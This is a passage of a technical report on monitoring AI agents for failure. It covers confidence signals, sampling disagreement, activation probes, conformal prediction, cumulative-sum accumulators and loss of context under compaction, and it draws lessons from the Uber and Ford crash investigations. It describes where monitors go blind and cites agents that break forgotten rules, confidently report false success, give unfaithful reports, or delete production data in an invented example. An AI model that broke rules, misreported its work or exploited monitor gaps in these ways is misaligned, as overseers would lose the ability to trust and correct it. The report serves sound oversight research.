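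AUROC can also mislead. In an example from Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, an agent attempts two coding tasks ten times each. It solves one task nine times and the other only once. Now give every run of the easy task a risk score of 0.1 and every run of the hard task 0.9, without looking at any of the runs. There are 100 ways to pair one of the ten failures with one of the ten successes:

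- In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the scores rank them correctly.
- In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task, so the scores tie.
- In one pair, the scores rank the runs the wrong way round.

The AUROC is (81 + 9) ÷ 100 = 0.90, although the scores contain no information about how any run went.

On the larger benchmarks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.9% of the pairs of runs being compared came from different tasks or different models. A score based only on past failure rates reached an AUROC of 0.945, as high as the best published results for monitors that use the agent's steps. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same model, monitors that used the first few steps scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Knowing that a task is hard can help a developer decide whether to give it to an agent, but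 a monitor has to assess the current run. Most published figures pool many tasks, so they probably overstate how useful a signal would be for that purpose.

Many studies also report how well a signal works "halfway through" a run, but nobody can identify that point until the run has ended. One monitor that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt scored 0.63 using the first quarter of a run, but 0.57 using a fixed number of turns that gave it about as much to work with.

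### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. A monitor can record the probability of each token the model chose, or the entropy of the whole distribution, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. The model already computes these probabilities to produce its output, but they partly measure wording. A model that is equally likely to write "Paris" or "It's Paris" will look uncertain even though both answers name the same city. These measures also reflect only what the model wrote, so a monitor cannot use them to detect that a tool returned stale data.

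Token probabilities have predicted failure modestly at best. Li and colleagues tested five open-weight models on three sets of research questions, with each model attempting every question eight times. The highest token entropy over a whole run had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.76. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, tested the probability of the full output on simulated customer-service tasks and got an AUROC of 0.30 for a shop and 0.21 for an airline. An AUROC of 0.21 is far below chance and means the signal usually ranked the runs in the wrong order, although they describe these results as close to random. In their main experiment, the same signal scored 0.55 for the same model on the same benchmark. Because the results vary this much, developers would need to test the signal on their own tasks.

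Stated confidence is even simpler, since the monitor just asks the model for a number. It was the best signal that Li and colleagues tested on single runs, with an average AUROC of 0.85 at the end of a run, but halfway through, no signal averaged more than 0.60. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever confidence at the halfway point was below 90% would have caught 96% of the failures. But only 64% of its alarms would have been right, which is hardly better than flagging every run, since 62% of all runs failed.

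Coding agents did worse in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Three models each attempted 100 software tasks, and a second copy of each model then reviewed the results and estimated the chance that each was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
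| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Estimates made before starting work distinguished successes from failures slightly better, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.64, though 100 tasks are too few to establish the difference. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters. It fell about as far in successful runs as in failed ones, so a monitor that treated falling confidence as a warning would have interrupted both.

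The reviewers could read the code but not run the tests, which may be one reason for the low scores. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, where agents could run commands and see the output, Li and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. They suggest these scores were also higher because commands change files, which makes it harder for an agent to abandon an approach, so its confidence in that approach better predicts how the task will end.

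In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, a review cost $0.23 per task, and a review in which the model was told to look for bugs cost $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-finding review cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, but it lowered confidence in good and bad work alike. Rescaling the ordinary estimates cut the error to 0.01. For Claude, the bug-finding review raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, but again there were too few tasks to be sure of the improvement.

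Stated confidence also tends to become more inflated as a run goes on. Lin and colleagues ran a small open model on 512 simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. The model understated its chance of success by 12 percentage points over the first ten steps and overstated it by 42 over the last ten. A second small model overstated its chance by 30 points early on and 83 points late. Averaging over the whole run hides this change, and so does a correction fitted to all steps together. On the multi-step questions, such a correction cut the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Developers who correct stated confidence should therefore fit separate corrections for early and late steps.

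### Disagreement among repeated samples

A model chooses its words partly at random, so a monitor can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Counting different strings of words would exaggerate the disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by first sorting the answers into groups with the same meaning, usually with a second model that judges whether each answer implies the other. If p(g) is the share of answers in group g, then:

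semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) × log₂ p(g)

where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose the monitor asks the agent five times what kind of server db-04 is. It gets "db-04 is the staging server", "this is staging", "it's the test copy", "db-04 is production" and "it's the live server". The first three answers mean the same thing, and so do the last two, so the shares are 0.6 and 0.4:

−(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits

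The maximum for two groups is 1 bit, so the two meanings here are nearly as evenly split as they can be. If four of the five answers had meant staging, the result would have been 0.72 bits, and if all five had, it would have been 0. Treating every wording as a separate answer would have given 2.32 bits in all these cases.

Another version of the measure weights each group by the probability the model gave to the answers in it. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, simple counting worked better, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84 across eight complete runs of each task, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 for the weighted version. Simple counting usually scored a little below stated confidence and took eight times as much computation.

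Sampling is harder to apply to actions than to answers. An agent can't safely delete the orders five times to test whether it acts consistently, but a monitor can sample the next command five times without running it. The monitor then has to determine which commands are equivalent. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries may return the same result, and that the same call may return different results after something else has changed. For deletions and payments, a developer can avoid much of this problem by comparing only what the action would affect, such as the folder or the account number.

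The inputs an agent gives its tools deserve the most attention. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models repeatedly on 19 tasks, for 1,140 runs in total. On scales where 1 means identical behaviour, the agents scored 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order but 0.69 for giving them the same inputs. A monitor that compared only tool names would count five deletions as matching even if they named different folders.

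The best evidence that disagreement between repeated runs predicts failure comes from *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026). Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, using tools to search for and retrieve documents. The models were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they took at most two different sequences of actions across the ten runs, and 41% to 65% of the time where they took four or more. Disagreement predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. On a smaller set of questions, its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for the models' stated confidence.

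Task difficulty again explains part of this, since hard questions lead to both varied searches and wrong answers. Among the easiest questions, the accuracy gap shrank to 7 to 17 points for three models and vanished for the fourth. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link between varied searches and wrong answers was clear for one model, weak for two and absent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Disagreement was more useful for deciding when to withhold an answer than for finding a better one. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points. For three of the four models, answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87% or 88%, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Disagreement also gave little early warning, as agreement on the second action alone had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

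### Readings of internal activations

As a language model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations, which only someone who runs the model can read. A developer can record them at each step of past runs, note which runs failed, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict failure from the activations. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. It adds almost no computation to a step.

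Probes did well in some tests. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested probes on three small open models doing tasks in Bash, SQL and Python. The probes consistently beat signals based on the models' output. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes probes that predicted failure after one round of a crafting game, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 for two small models. In a simulated online shop, the AUROC for one model rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third.

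Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues dispute what such scores mean. They trained probes to predict failure from two open models' activations in the first few turns of a run. Each model had attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times. When they compared only runs of the same task, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. For one of the models, the data ruled out an AUROC above about 0.55. Other probes identified the code repository from the same activations, sometimes perfectly. A probe can therefore seem to predict failure when it has only detected that the task is difficult.

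This does not show that the earlier probes were doing the same thing. They were used on smaller models in different environments, and weaker agents may fail in more obvious ways. Comparing repeated attempts at the same game or purchase would settle the question. Until someone has done this, a developer with access to activations who sees a high pooled score should run that comparison before relying on the probe.

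### Changes of plan and repeated tool errors

The label changes at Tempe most closely resemble an agent repeatedly changing its account of one fixed fact, such as whether db-04 is a staging server. None of these studies measured how well such reversals predict failure. The closest measure is disagreement among samples, which also captures conflicting answers to one question. However, it compares separate attempts, whereas the labels at Tempe changed over time.

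Changes of plan are easier to find than reversals about facts, but harder to interpret. Li and colleagues searched agents' text for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". On their main set of web-research questions, runs averaged 8.5 such changes, and an alarm at every change would have sounded in 87% of runs. A change of plan is not necessarily a mistake. One agent looked for a headmaster who later became an ambassador, found nothing, tried searching by his Nobel prize-winning pupil, and found him by combining the two. But if an agent describes the same server as staging at one step and production at the next, at least one description is wrong. A monitor should therefore count reversals about facts separately from changes of plan.

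Earlier confidence readings become less relevant when an agent changes its plan. In the five steps before an agent's last change of plan, the correlation between its confidence and whether it ended up right was below 0.15. Five steps after the change, it was between 0.3 and 0.5. It's impossible to tell during a run which change will be the last, but a live monitor can discount confidence that the agent expressed about an abandoned plan.

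Counting reversals of either kind works only if the agent writes down its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that written reasoning is becoming a less dependable signal.

The tool log records failed and repeated tool calls, so a monitor can count them without relying on anything the agent wrote. Ma and colleagues looked at failed runs and picked out the step their method rated most anomalous. On average, that step scored 0.98 for repetition and 0.88 for lack of progress. These scores suggest that both may be useful warning signs, but Ma and colleagues describe only failed runs, and successful agents also retry commands. Their anomaly rating may also have favoured repetitive steps.

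Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared failures with successes on the same task, using a predictor that combined error messages, repetition, message lengths and the variety of tools used. On about 80,000 coding runs by Llama 3 models, its AUROC was 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five, 0.60 after ten and 0.65 after twenty. On 67,000 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder, a similar predictor stayed at about 0.50, the level of chance, throughout. Across 17 models, failures were generally harder to predict in more capable models. Today's best models are stronger than most of those in the study, so a rising error count will probably give little warning of their failures.

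These figures are about whether a whole task fails, but many monitors have to predict whether an agent will do damage. An agent can get a research question wrong without damaging anything, or finish its task after deleting the wrong folder on the way. Lin and colleagues make a related point about two runs that are equally likely to fail. If one agent has opened the wrong file and the other is about to email the wrong person, only the second needs stopping.

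How good a signal has to be also depends on the action it triggers. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated that abandoning runs early would let an agent solve more tasks on a fixed budget only if the monitor's AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Abandoning a run discards all its work, so false alarms do a lot of harm. A much weaker signal could justify looking up db-04 in a list of servers, which takes one step.

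### When the agent is steadily wrong

All of the signals based on instability fail if the agent makes the same mistake every time. Mehta measured the share of each model's errors that came on questions where it had behaved consistently, taking no more than two different sequences of actions in ten runs. The share was 25% for Llama 3.1 70B and 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate and most consistent of the four models. A monitor that looked for varied behaviour would have missed most of Claude's errors.

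The problem was worst on hard questions. In 61 cases, a model behaved consistently on a question that the models usually got wrong, and the automatic marking scored 52 of these as incorrect. About 30% of those 52 were marking errors, such as rejecting "Kelly Osbourne" because the expected answer was "Kelly Lee Osbourne". In the rest, the model reached the same wrong answer by much the same route each time. Mehta suggests that an early wrong action commits the agent to a wrong path, which would also explain why majority voting helped so little.

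An agent's stated confidence does not reliably reveal its mistakes. In the household tasks that Lin and colleagues ran, a planner that came with the simulation identified the first step where each agent went wrong. The two small models reported average confidence of 86% and 84% in that step, but only 10% and 8% of their runs with an error went on to succeed.

Asking other models may not help much either. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before any work began, whether an attempt at each coding task would succeed. The models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the researchers told reviewers to look for faults in the finished work, agreement fell to 44%, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. Similar models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct prediction than it seems.

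The Cruise car that hit an articulated bus may also have been consistently wrong about the bus's position, since nothing in the company's account suggests that the car's estimate wavered. In the invented example, an agent that wrote "staging" at every step would never have triggered the counter, even though the settings file contained live payment keys. A monitor would have had to check for those keys directly.

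### Conformal prediction as a rule for asking for help

Conformal prediction uses the agent's record on past decisions to turn an uncertainty signal into a rule for when to ask a person. It produces a set of plausible options, and the agent proceeds only if the set contains exactly one. Mehta notes that researchers have applied the method to robot planning.

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out "the old project folder" and several folders fit the description. The developer sets up the rule as follows.

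1. Collect past requests for which someone has confirmed the right folder, say 99 of them.
2. For each one, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the right folder. The score is high when the agent was wrong.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate, α, such as 10%.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90. Suppose it is 0.70.
5. For a new request, keep every folder whose score would be 0.70 or less, which means every folder with a probability of at least 30%.

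If the agent gives three folders probabilities of 91%, 6% and 3%, one folder remains and the agent goes ahead. If it gives them 62%, 33% and 5%, two remain, and the agent asks which one the user meant. The probabilities could come from the model's token probabilities or from repeated sampling, using the share of samples that chose each folder.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right folder at least 90% of the time, on average. This holds even if the agent's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the cut-off is based on how often the agent has been wrong. Confident errors in the past raise the cut-off. If the agent had given the right folder almost no probability in more than a tenth of past cases, the cut-off would be close to 1, nearly every folder would stay in the set, and the agent would ask almost every time. The rule can therefore account for consistent errors, but only by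 making the agent ask more often about everything.

The average also covers all requests, including those on which the agent asks. If the agent goes ahead without asking on half of all requests, all the misses could fall in that half, and it would then choose the wrong folder in 20% of the cases it handled alone. A developer who cares most about unsupervised deletions should measure their error rate separately.

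The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that someone who saw the new decision shuffled together with the past ones could not tell which was new. This is plausible for separate requests from the same group of users. It was also plausible in Mehta's experiments, where each question was independent and the tools changed nothing. In those experiments, answering only when repeated runs agreed worked about as well as a conformal rule fitted to 70% of the questions.

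Long tasks strain the assumption because each step depends on the ones before it. By step 40, an agent is working with files it has edited, notes it has written and mistakes it has made, so its decisions may be quite unlike those at step 2. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that users adapt to earlier answers, document collections change, and developers update the model. The household tasks show what could go wrong. A cut-off fitted mostly to early steps, when the model understated its chances, would leave too few options in the set at late steps, when it overstated them. The agent would therefore ask for help least often at the late steps, where it needed help most.

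One partial remedy is to adjust α during use, lowering it after a miss so that the sets grow. Another is to treat each complete task as a single example, since separate tasks may be exchangeable even when the steps within them are not. The developer then needs many completed tasks to set the cut-off. According to Lin and colleagues, standard conformal methods still do not directly cover a run in which every step depends on the whole history.

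### How uncertainty carries from step to step

A monitor may also need to estimate whether the whole task is still on course. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) treats this joint uncertainty over the full trajectory as the proper target for agents. Multiplying the probabilities of getting each step right gives the probability of getting them all right only if a mistake at one step has no bearing on the others. Under that assumption, an agent with a 95% chance of getting each of 20 steps right has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of getting them all right.

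Lin and colleagues show how far off the product of the steps' probabilities can be, using two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so the product is 25%. If both steps succeed on heads, the true chance that both succeed is 50%. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, that chance is zero. Each step's probability is perfectly calibrated in both cases, so better calibration would not fix the error.

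In the household tasks, a run that succeeded at one step was more likely to succeed at others, so multiplying the success rates of individual steps underestimated the share of error-free runs. At step 20 the product was 49%, but 62% of runs were error-free. At step 50 the figures were 14% and 27%. Multiplying an agent's stated confidences adds another error, because any overconfidence compounds. In a separate test with chains of four questions, calibration error rose from between 0.16 and 0.20 on single answers to between 0.36 and 0.53 for the whole chain. Errors on different answers seemed to be linked in only one set of chains, and only weakly. In that set, overconfidence in single answers accounted for about ten times as much of the whole-chain error as the link did.

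Newer methods are designed to account for how one step affects another. *SAUP* (2024) weights the uncertainty at each step according to the agent's situation, so that uncertainty at an important moment counts for more. Learning those weights requires hand-labeled examples. *UProp* (2025) separates the uncertainty in the current decision from the uncertainty inherited from earlier ones. It estimates the inherited part by sampling many possible decisions, which can slow the agent down.

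The method that Ma and colleagues propose, called RUPA, follows links between steps instead of simply counting back through time. It connects a step to earlier ones that it continues, repeats or responds to, and computes:

risk now = a × (uncertainty of this step) + b × (uncertainty inherited from linked steps)

where a and b are fixed weights. In the staging-server example, the agent might be quite sure about its deletion command, with an uncertainty of 0.1. The command depends on the agent's earlier guess about db-04, which might have an uncertainty of 0.7. With both weights at 0.5, the risk is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4, four times what the command alone would suggest. Doubts about an unrelated file would add little, however recent they were.

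Ma and colleagues compared these methods on customer-service, command-line and general research tasks. These are the average AUROCs for three of their six models.

| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, with no links between steps | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| UProp | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| SAUP | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Tracer, another recent method | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
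| RUPA | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Every method beat plain entropy for all three models, so tracking uncertainty from step to step seems to help. But the gains were small, and the choice of model made more difference than the choice of method. The comparison pools many tasks, so some of the improvement may come from recognising hard tasks.

All these methods start from an estimate of how uncertain the agent was at each step, and *SAUP* lists errors in those estimates among its limitations. If the agent had been sure from the start that db-04 was a staging server, they would have carried almost no uncertainty forward to the deletion.

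## Making the monitor remember earlier steps

A monitor with a good signal can still fail if it discards its earlier readings. Crash investigators have found this design fault twice, in the software that drove Uber's test vehicle in Tempe in 2018 and in the system that monitored the driver of a Ford in San Antonio in 2024.

### How Uber's software lost the pedestrian's history

Uber's software predicted an object's path partly from its tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had already located it. Whenever the object's label changed, the software stopped using that history. As a result, according to the NTSB timeline, the software treated the lidar detection as a new object 5.2 seconds before impact and could not determine its velocity.

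Software can't calculate a person's speed from a single position. Suppose a person is 6 m from the car's lane at one moment and 4.6 m from it a second later. She is walking towards the lane at 1.4 m/s and will reach it in a little over three seconds. Without the first position, the software can't tell whether she is walking or standing still. In Tempe, the software had to start again without the earlier positions each time it changed its label for the pedestrian.

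The earlier positions were measurements of where the object had been, so a new guess about what the object was gave no reason to discard them. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep all of an object's previous positions when its label changes, and to predict paths from those positions as well as from the goals that go with the new label. Uber tested this change together with others when it reran the crash data.

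### Ford's resetting timer

BlueCruise uses a camera to track the driver's eyes and head, and alerts drivers who look away from the road for 5 continuous seconds. In the cars that crashed, looking at the road for only 0.2 seconds reset this timer.

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the infotainment screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He was looking away from the road for four of the five seconds, but never for as long as 2 seconds at a time. The NTSB concluded that his glances at the road were too short for him to notice the stationary Honda ahead, but long enough for the system to count him as attentive.

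The timer did catch his longer glances, alerting him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. From these alerts and the final glances, the Board estimated that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That may be a little high, because most of the glance that triggered the first alert fell outside the 30 seconds. The total could be as low as 10 seconds.

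The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates car safety, gives its top ratings only to cars with a system that adds up the driver's short glances away from the road. The system must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB recommended that Ford warn drivers about accumulated short glances, and that NHTSA require such warnings in all new cars with partial automation. It is unclear whether such a rule would have prevented the San Antonio crash, because the camera's record covers only the last five seconds. If the driver looked at the road for 2 seconds just after the second alert, Euro NCAP's count would also have restarted.

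### A running total instead of a timer

An accumulator is a running total that rises while something is wrong and falls gradually once the problem stops. Suppose a driver repeatedly looks away from the road for 4 seconds and back for 0.5. One monitor uses a timer with a 5-second limit, which resets whenever the driver looks back. The other uses an accumulator that adds one unit for each second the driver looks away, subtracts one for each second the driver looks at the road, and sounds an alarm when the total reaches 5.

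| Time (seconds) | What the driver has just done | Timer | Accumulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Looked away for 4 seconds | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4.5 | Looked back for 0.5 seconds | 0 | 3.5 |
| 6.0 | Looked away for 1.5 seconds | 1.5 | 5.0 (alarm) |
| 8.5 | Looked away for 2.5 seconds more | 4.0 | 7.5 |

The accumulator fires at 6.0 seconds. The timer never fires, however long the driver goes on like this.

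The general form of the accumulator is the cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t reaches h

Here x_t is the signal at step t, k is the amount subtracted at every step, and h is the threshold. In the driver's case, x_t is 2 for each second of looking away and 0 for each second of looking at the road, k is 1 and h is 5. The total can't fall below zero, so good behaviour can't offset later lapses. Without this limit, an hour of careful driving would take the total to −3,600, and the driver could then look away for an hour before the alarm sounded.

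The value of k determines what counts as suspicious. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies the test to a model's written reasoning and gives the theory behind it. The amount added at each step should be the logarithm of how much more likely the reading is when something is wrong than when all is well. If readings follow a bell curve of the same width σ in both cases, with an average of μ₀ normally and μ₁ during a failure, that logarithm is

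(μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ σ² × (x − (μ₀ + μ₁) ÷ 2)

so k should be halfway between the two averages. For a signal that averages 0 in good runs and 1 in bad ones, k is 0.5.

Raising the threshold h reduces false alarms but slows detection. If the signal settles at an average m above k, the total climbs by about m − k per step and takes roughly h ÷ (m − k) steps to reach the threshold. With k at 0.5 and h at 4, a signal averaging 2.5 sets off the alarm in about 2 steps, and one averaging 1 does so in about 8. A signal averaging 0.4 rarely sets it off, because the total keeps drifting back to zero. Doubling h doubles the delay but usually cuts false alarms by far more than half, since a long run of high readings rarely happens by chance. The test therefore suits sustained changes and is slow to react to a single moderate spike.

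The counter in the staging-server example, which fired at the third change in the agent's notes, is a cumulative sum with k at 0 and h at 3. Its total never falls, so in a task of several hundred steps, three unrelated changes would eventually set it off. Setting k to 0.1 and h to 2 fixes this. The agent's notes changed at steps 5, 7, 10 and 12, so the total reaches 0.9 at step 5, 1.7 at step 7 and 2.4 at step 10, and the alarm still sounds at the third change. If the changes came fifty steps apart, the total would return to zero between them.

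The total also gives a rough idea of when the trouble began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) notes that the usual estimate is the last time the total was zero. In the example, that was step 4, just before the agent found the live payment keys.

Some resets are justified. The engineers in that example restarted the count whenever the agent opened a new connection, because its notes then described a different server. Uber's software, by contrast, started over when it reclassified an object, although the object was the same. But if the agent lost its connection to db-04 and reopened it, the engineers' rule would erase the count for that server. Keeping a separate count for each server would avoid this.

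Counting steps is also better than counting seconds when monitoring an agent. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) warns about monitors whose totals decay by the clock, because the time between an agent's actions varies enormously. If the total halves every five minutes, it falls by three quarters while an agent waits ten minutes for tests to finish, even though the agent has done nothing to justify the drop. The cumulative sum test subtracts k once per observation, so the agent's pace makes no difference.

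### Judging one action or the trajectory so far

Some guardrails for agents have no memory. *EMBGuard* (2026), a safety check for robots, receives only each proposed action and a picture of the scene at that moment. That may be enough if the hazard is visible in the picture, but it can't catch mosaic actions, such as saving a customer list to a file and then uploading the file. *BraveGuard* (2026) trains its guard models on complete runs because earlier file access or network activity can change whether an action is safe.

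Dubey's *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) measured how the value of memory depends on the time available. The experiment used 1,002 agent runs with planted faults, such as looping or drifting away from the goal. One monitor scored how unusual each step looked on its own. The other predicted each step from the earlier ones and kept a cumulative sum of the prediction errors.

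| Steps left in the run after the fault | Extra failures caught by the monitor with memory |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

The monitors differed in more than memory, so the cumulative sum may not explain the whole gap. But the gap grew as the formula predicts, because the sum needs several steps to reach its threshold. On two collections of short runs, the monitor without memory was better at telling failures from successes.

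Many real failures may be too quick for an accumulator to catch. Dubey also tried the monitor on a public collection of agent runs in which 61% of the failures ended within three steps of the decisive error. With a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of good runs, it caught only 5% of the failures, so it was useless there. It also missed very slow drift. If the drift registers so weakly at each step that every reading stays below k, the accumulator's total stays near zero.

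In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) had more success monitoring an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots. At each step, their monitor combined six signals, including how much the agent wrote, how often it mentioned trying something else, and whether the screen showed anything new. They set k at 0.5 and chose h using only successful runs. The test caught 42% of the 71 failures, and it caught half of those at least 31 steps before the end. It raised a false alarm in 6.6% of the 290 successful runs. A model that judged single screenshots predicted failure no better than chance.

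Much of that success came from the length of the runs. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones, which gave the total more time to build up. When Kumar and colleagues tested the cumulative sum on runs they had not used to set it up, it caught 41% of failures. An alarm that went off after a fixed number of steps caught 34% at a similar false-alarm rate. The cumulative sum caught none of the failures in the media-player and document tasks. The failures it missed were typically quick ones, in which the agent showed little sign of trouble and then confidently reported success.

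A language model can read the full history instead of reducing it to one number, as an accumulator does. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small model as an auditor. At every step, it reads the whole trajectory so far and either lets the run continue or raises an alarm and identifies the step where the decisive error occurred. They scored auditors by Exact-F1, which is high only if an auditor finds most of the decisive errors, places them at exactly the right step, and raises few other alarms. The trained auditor scored 66.4 out of 100 and raised false alarms in 2.4% of good runs. The best of the larger commercial models they tried, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 46.6 and raised false alarms in 43.2% of good runs.

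All of these auditors read the same history, so the experiment doesn't measure how much memory helps. It does show that a capable model can see the whole trajectory and still judge it badly. Part of the problem is that an auditor can make a mistake at every step. In a ten-step run, a false-alarm rate of 5.5% per step would produce a false alarm in 43% of good runs, if the mistakes were independent. The small model also had an advantage because it was trained on runs from the same collection as the test. On a separate collection, it named the right step 58% of the time, against 38% for GPT-4.1, the best of the untrained models.

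### What disappears when context is summarised

A monitor can use earlier steps only if a record of them still exists. When an agent's context window fills up, the software running the agent usually replaces the older text with a summary, a process called compaction. These summaries tend to keep what the agent needs to finish its task but omit the rules for how to do it.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models over 1,323 runs with rules that they reliably obeyed while the rules were visible. After compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs. They committed no violations when the summary kept the rule, but did so in 38% of runs when the summary left it out. Together, these figures imply that the summary dropped the rule about four times in five. The effect was about eight times larger for a company's own policies than for general safety norms. This makes sense, since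 a model may have learned in training not to cause obvious harm, but it can know about a company's ban on Friday changes only from its context.

Standard agent tests can hide the problem. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that most benchmarks set a fixed goal, involve no user, and let the agent keep its files, so it can recover much of what it lost by rereading its own work. In real sessions, many of the user's instructions exist only in the conversation, and compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) lists possible results, including tool calls the user had forbidden, disclosure of private information, and skipped verification steps.

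Chen's proposed remedy is to pin the rules, which means copying them word for word into the context after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in the main tests, although Chen also reports cases where it fails. It works only for rules that somebody has identified in advance, and nobody would have known to pin the fact that a settings file on db-04 contained live payment keys.

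A monitor that reads only the agent's context loses any information removed from it. Suppose compaction happens after step 8 in the staging-server example, and the summary describes the agent as "connected to db-04 (staging)" but omits the payment keys. If the monitor rebuilds its total from the remaining context, it starts again at zero. The changes at steps 10 and 12 then bring the total to only 1.7, which doesn't trigger the alarm, and the agent deletes the orders. The monitor therefore needs its own record, taken directly from the tool log and stored outside the agent's context.

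The same thing happens if the monitor restarts along with the session. Developers can prevent this by attaching the monitor's record to the task instead of the session.

Handing work to another agent is harder, because the second agent may know only what the first one wrote. Zhang and colleagues observe that later agents easily accept an earlier agent's error and build on it. A summary can also introduce new mistakes. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines handoff notes containing policies that nothing in the original work supports. "db-04 is staging" is a poor handoff note because it gives a conclusion without the evidence. A better note would be "The request mentions staging, but db-04 holds live payment keys (settings file, step 5)," which the next agent and its monitor can check.

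If a monitor can't keep everything, it should keep the beginning of a run over the middle. *MCAIR* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's internal activations to detect unfaithful reports by agents. When the researchers removed its information about the first step, its F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, dropped by 6 to 11 points out of 100 in three models. Removing the steps between the first and last lowered the score by less than 2 points. The researchers suggest that the first step matters because it contains the agent's plan and expectations. Their result may not apply to other kinds of failure, and in the staging-server example the crucial evidence came in the middle.

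### What memory costs

A monitor that remembers earlier steps can also keep its alarm on for too long. If a burst of errors drives the total to 20, with k at 0.5 and h at 5, the alarm will stay on for another 30 steps even if the agent then fixes the problem and the signal drops to zero at once. Capping the total a little above h shortens this delay.

Another option is to reset the total when new evidence settles the question. If the company's server list had confirmed that db-04 was a staging server, the monitor could have reset its suspicion total for that server. But the evidence has to be good enough. A 0.2-second glance, for example, was poor evidence that a driver had taken in the road ahead.

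One false alarm can also make later ones more likely. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance. The monitor adds a stretch of sensor readings to its history only if the readings pass its check, so after one wrong rejection the history is out of date and the next readings are more likely to fail too. When the researchers set the threshold using separate stretches of readings, the monitor raised more false alarms than they had allowed for. Setting it on whole runs, with the memory operating as it would in use, brought false alarms below their 5% limit on both datasets. Any monitor with memory needs this kind of calibration, because its output at one step affects its output at later ones.

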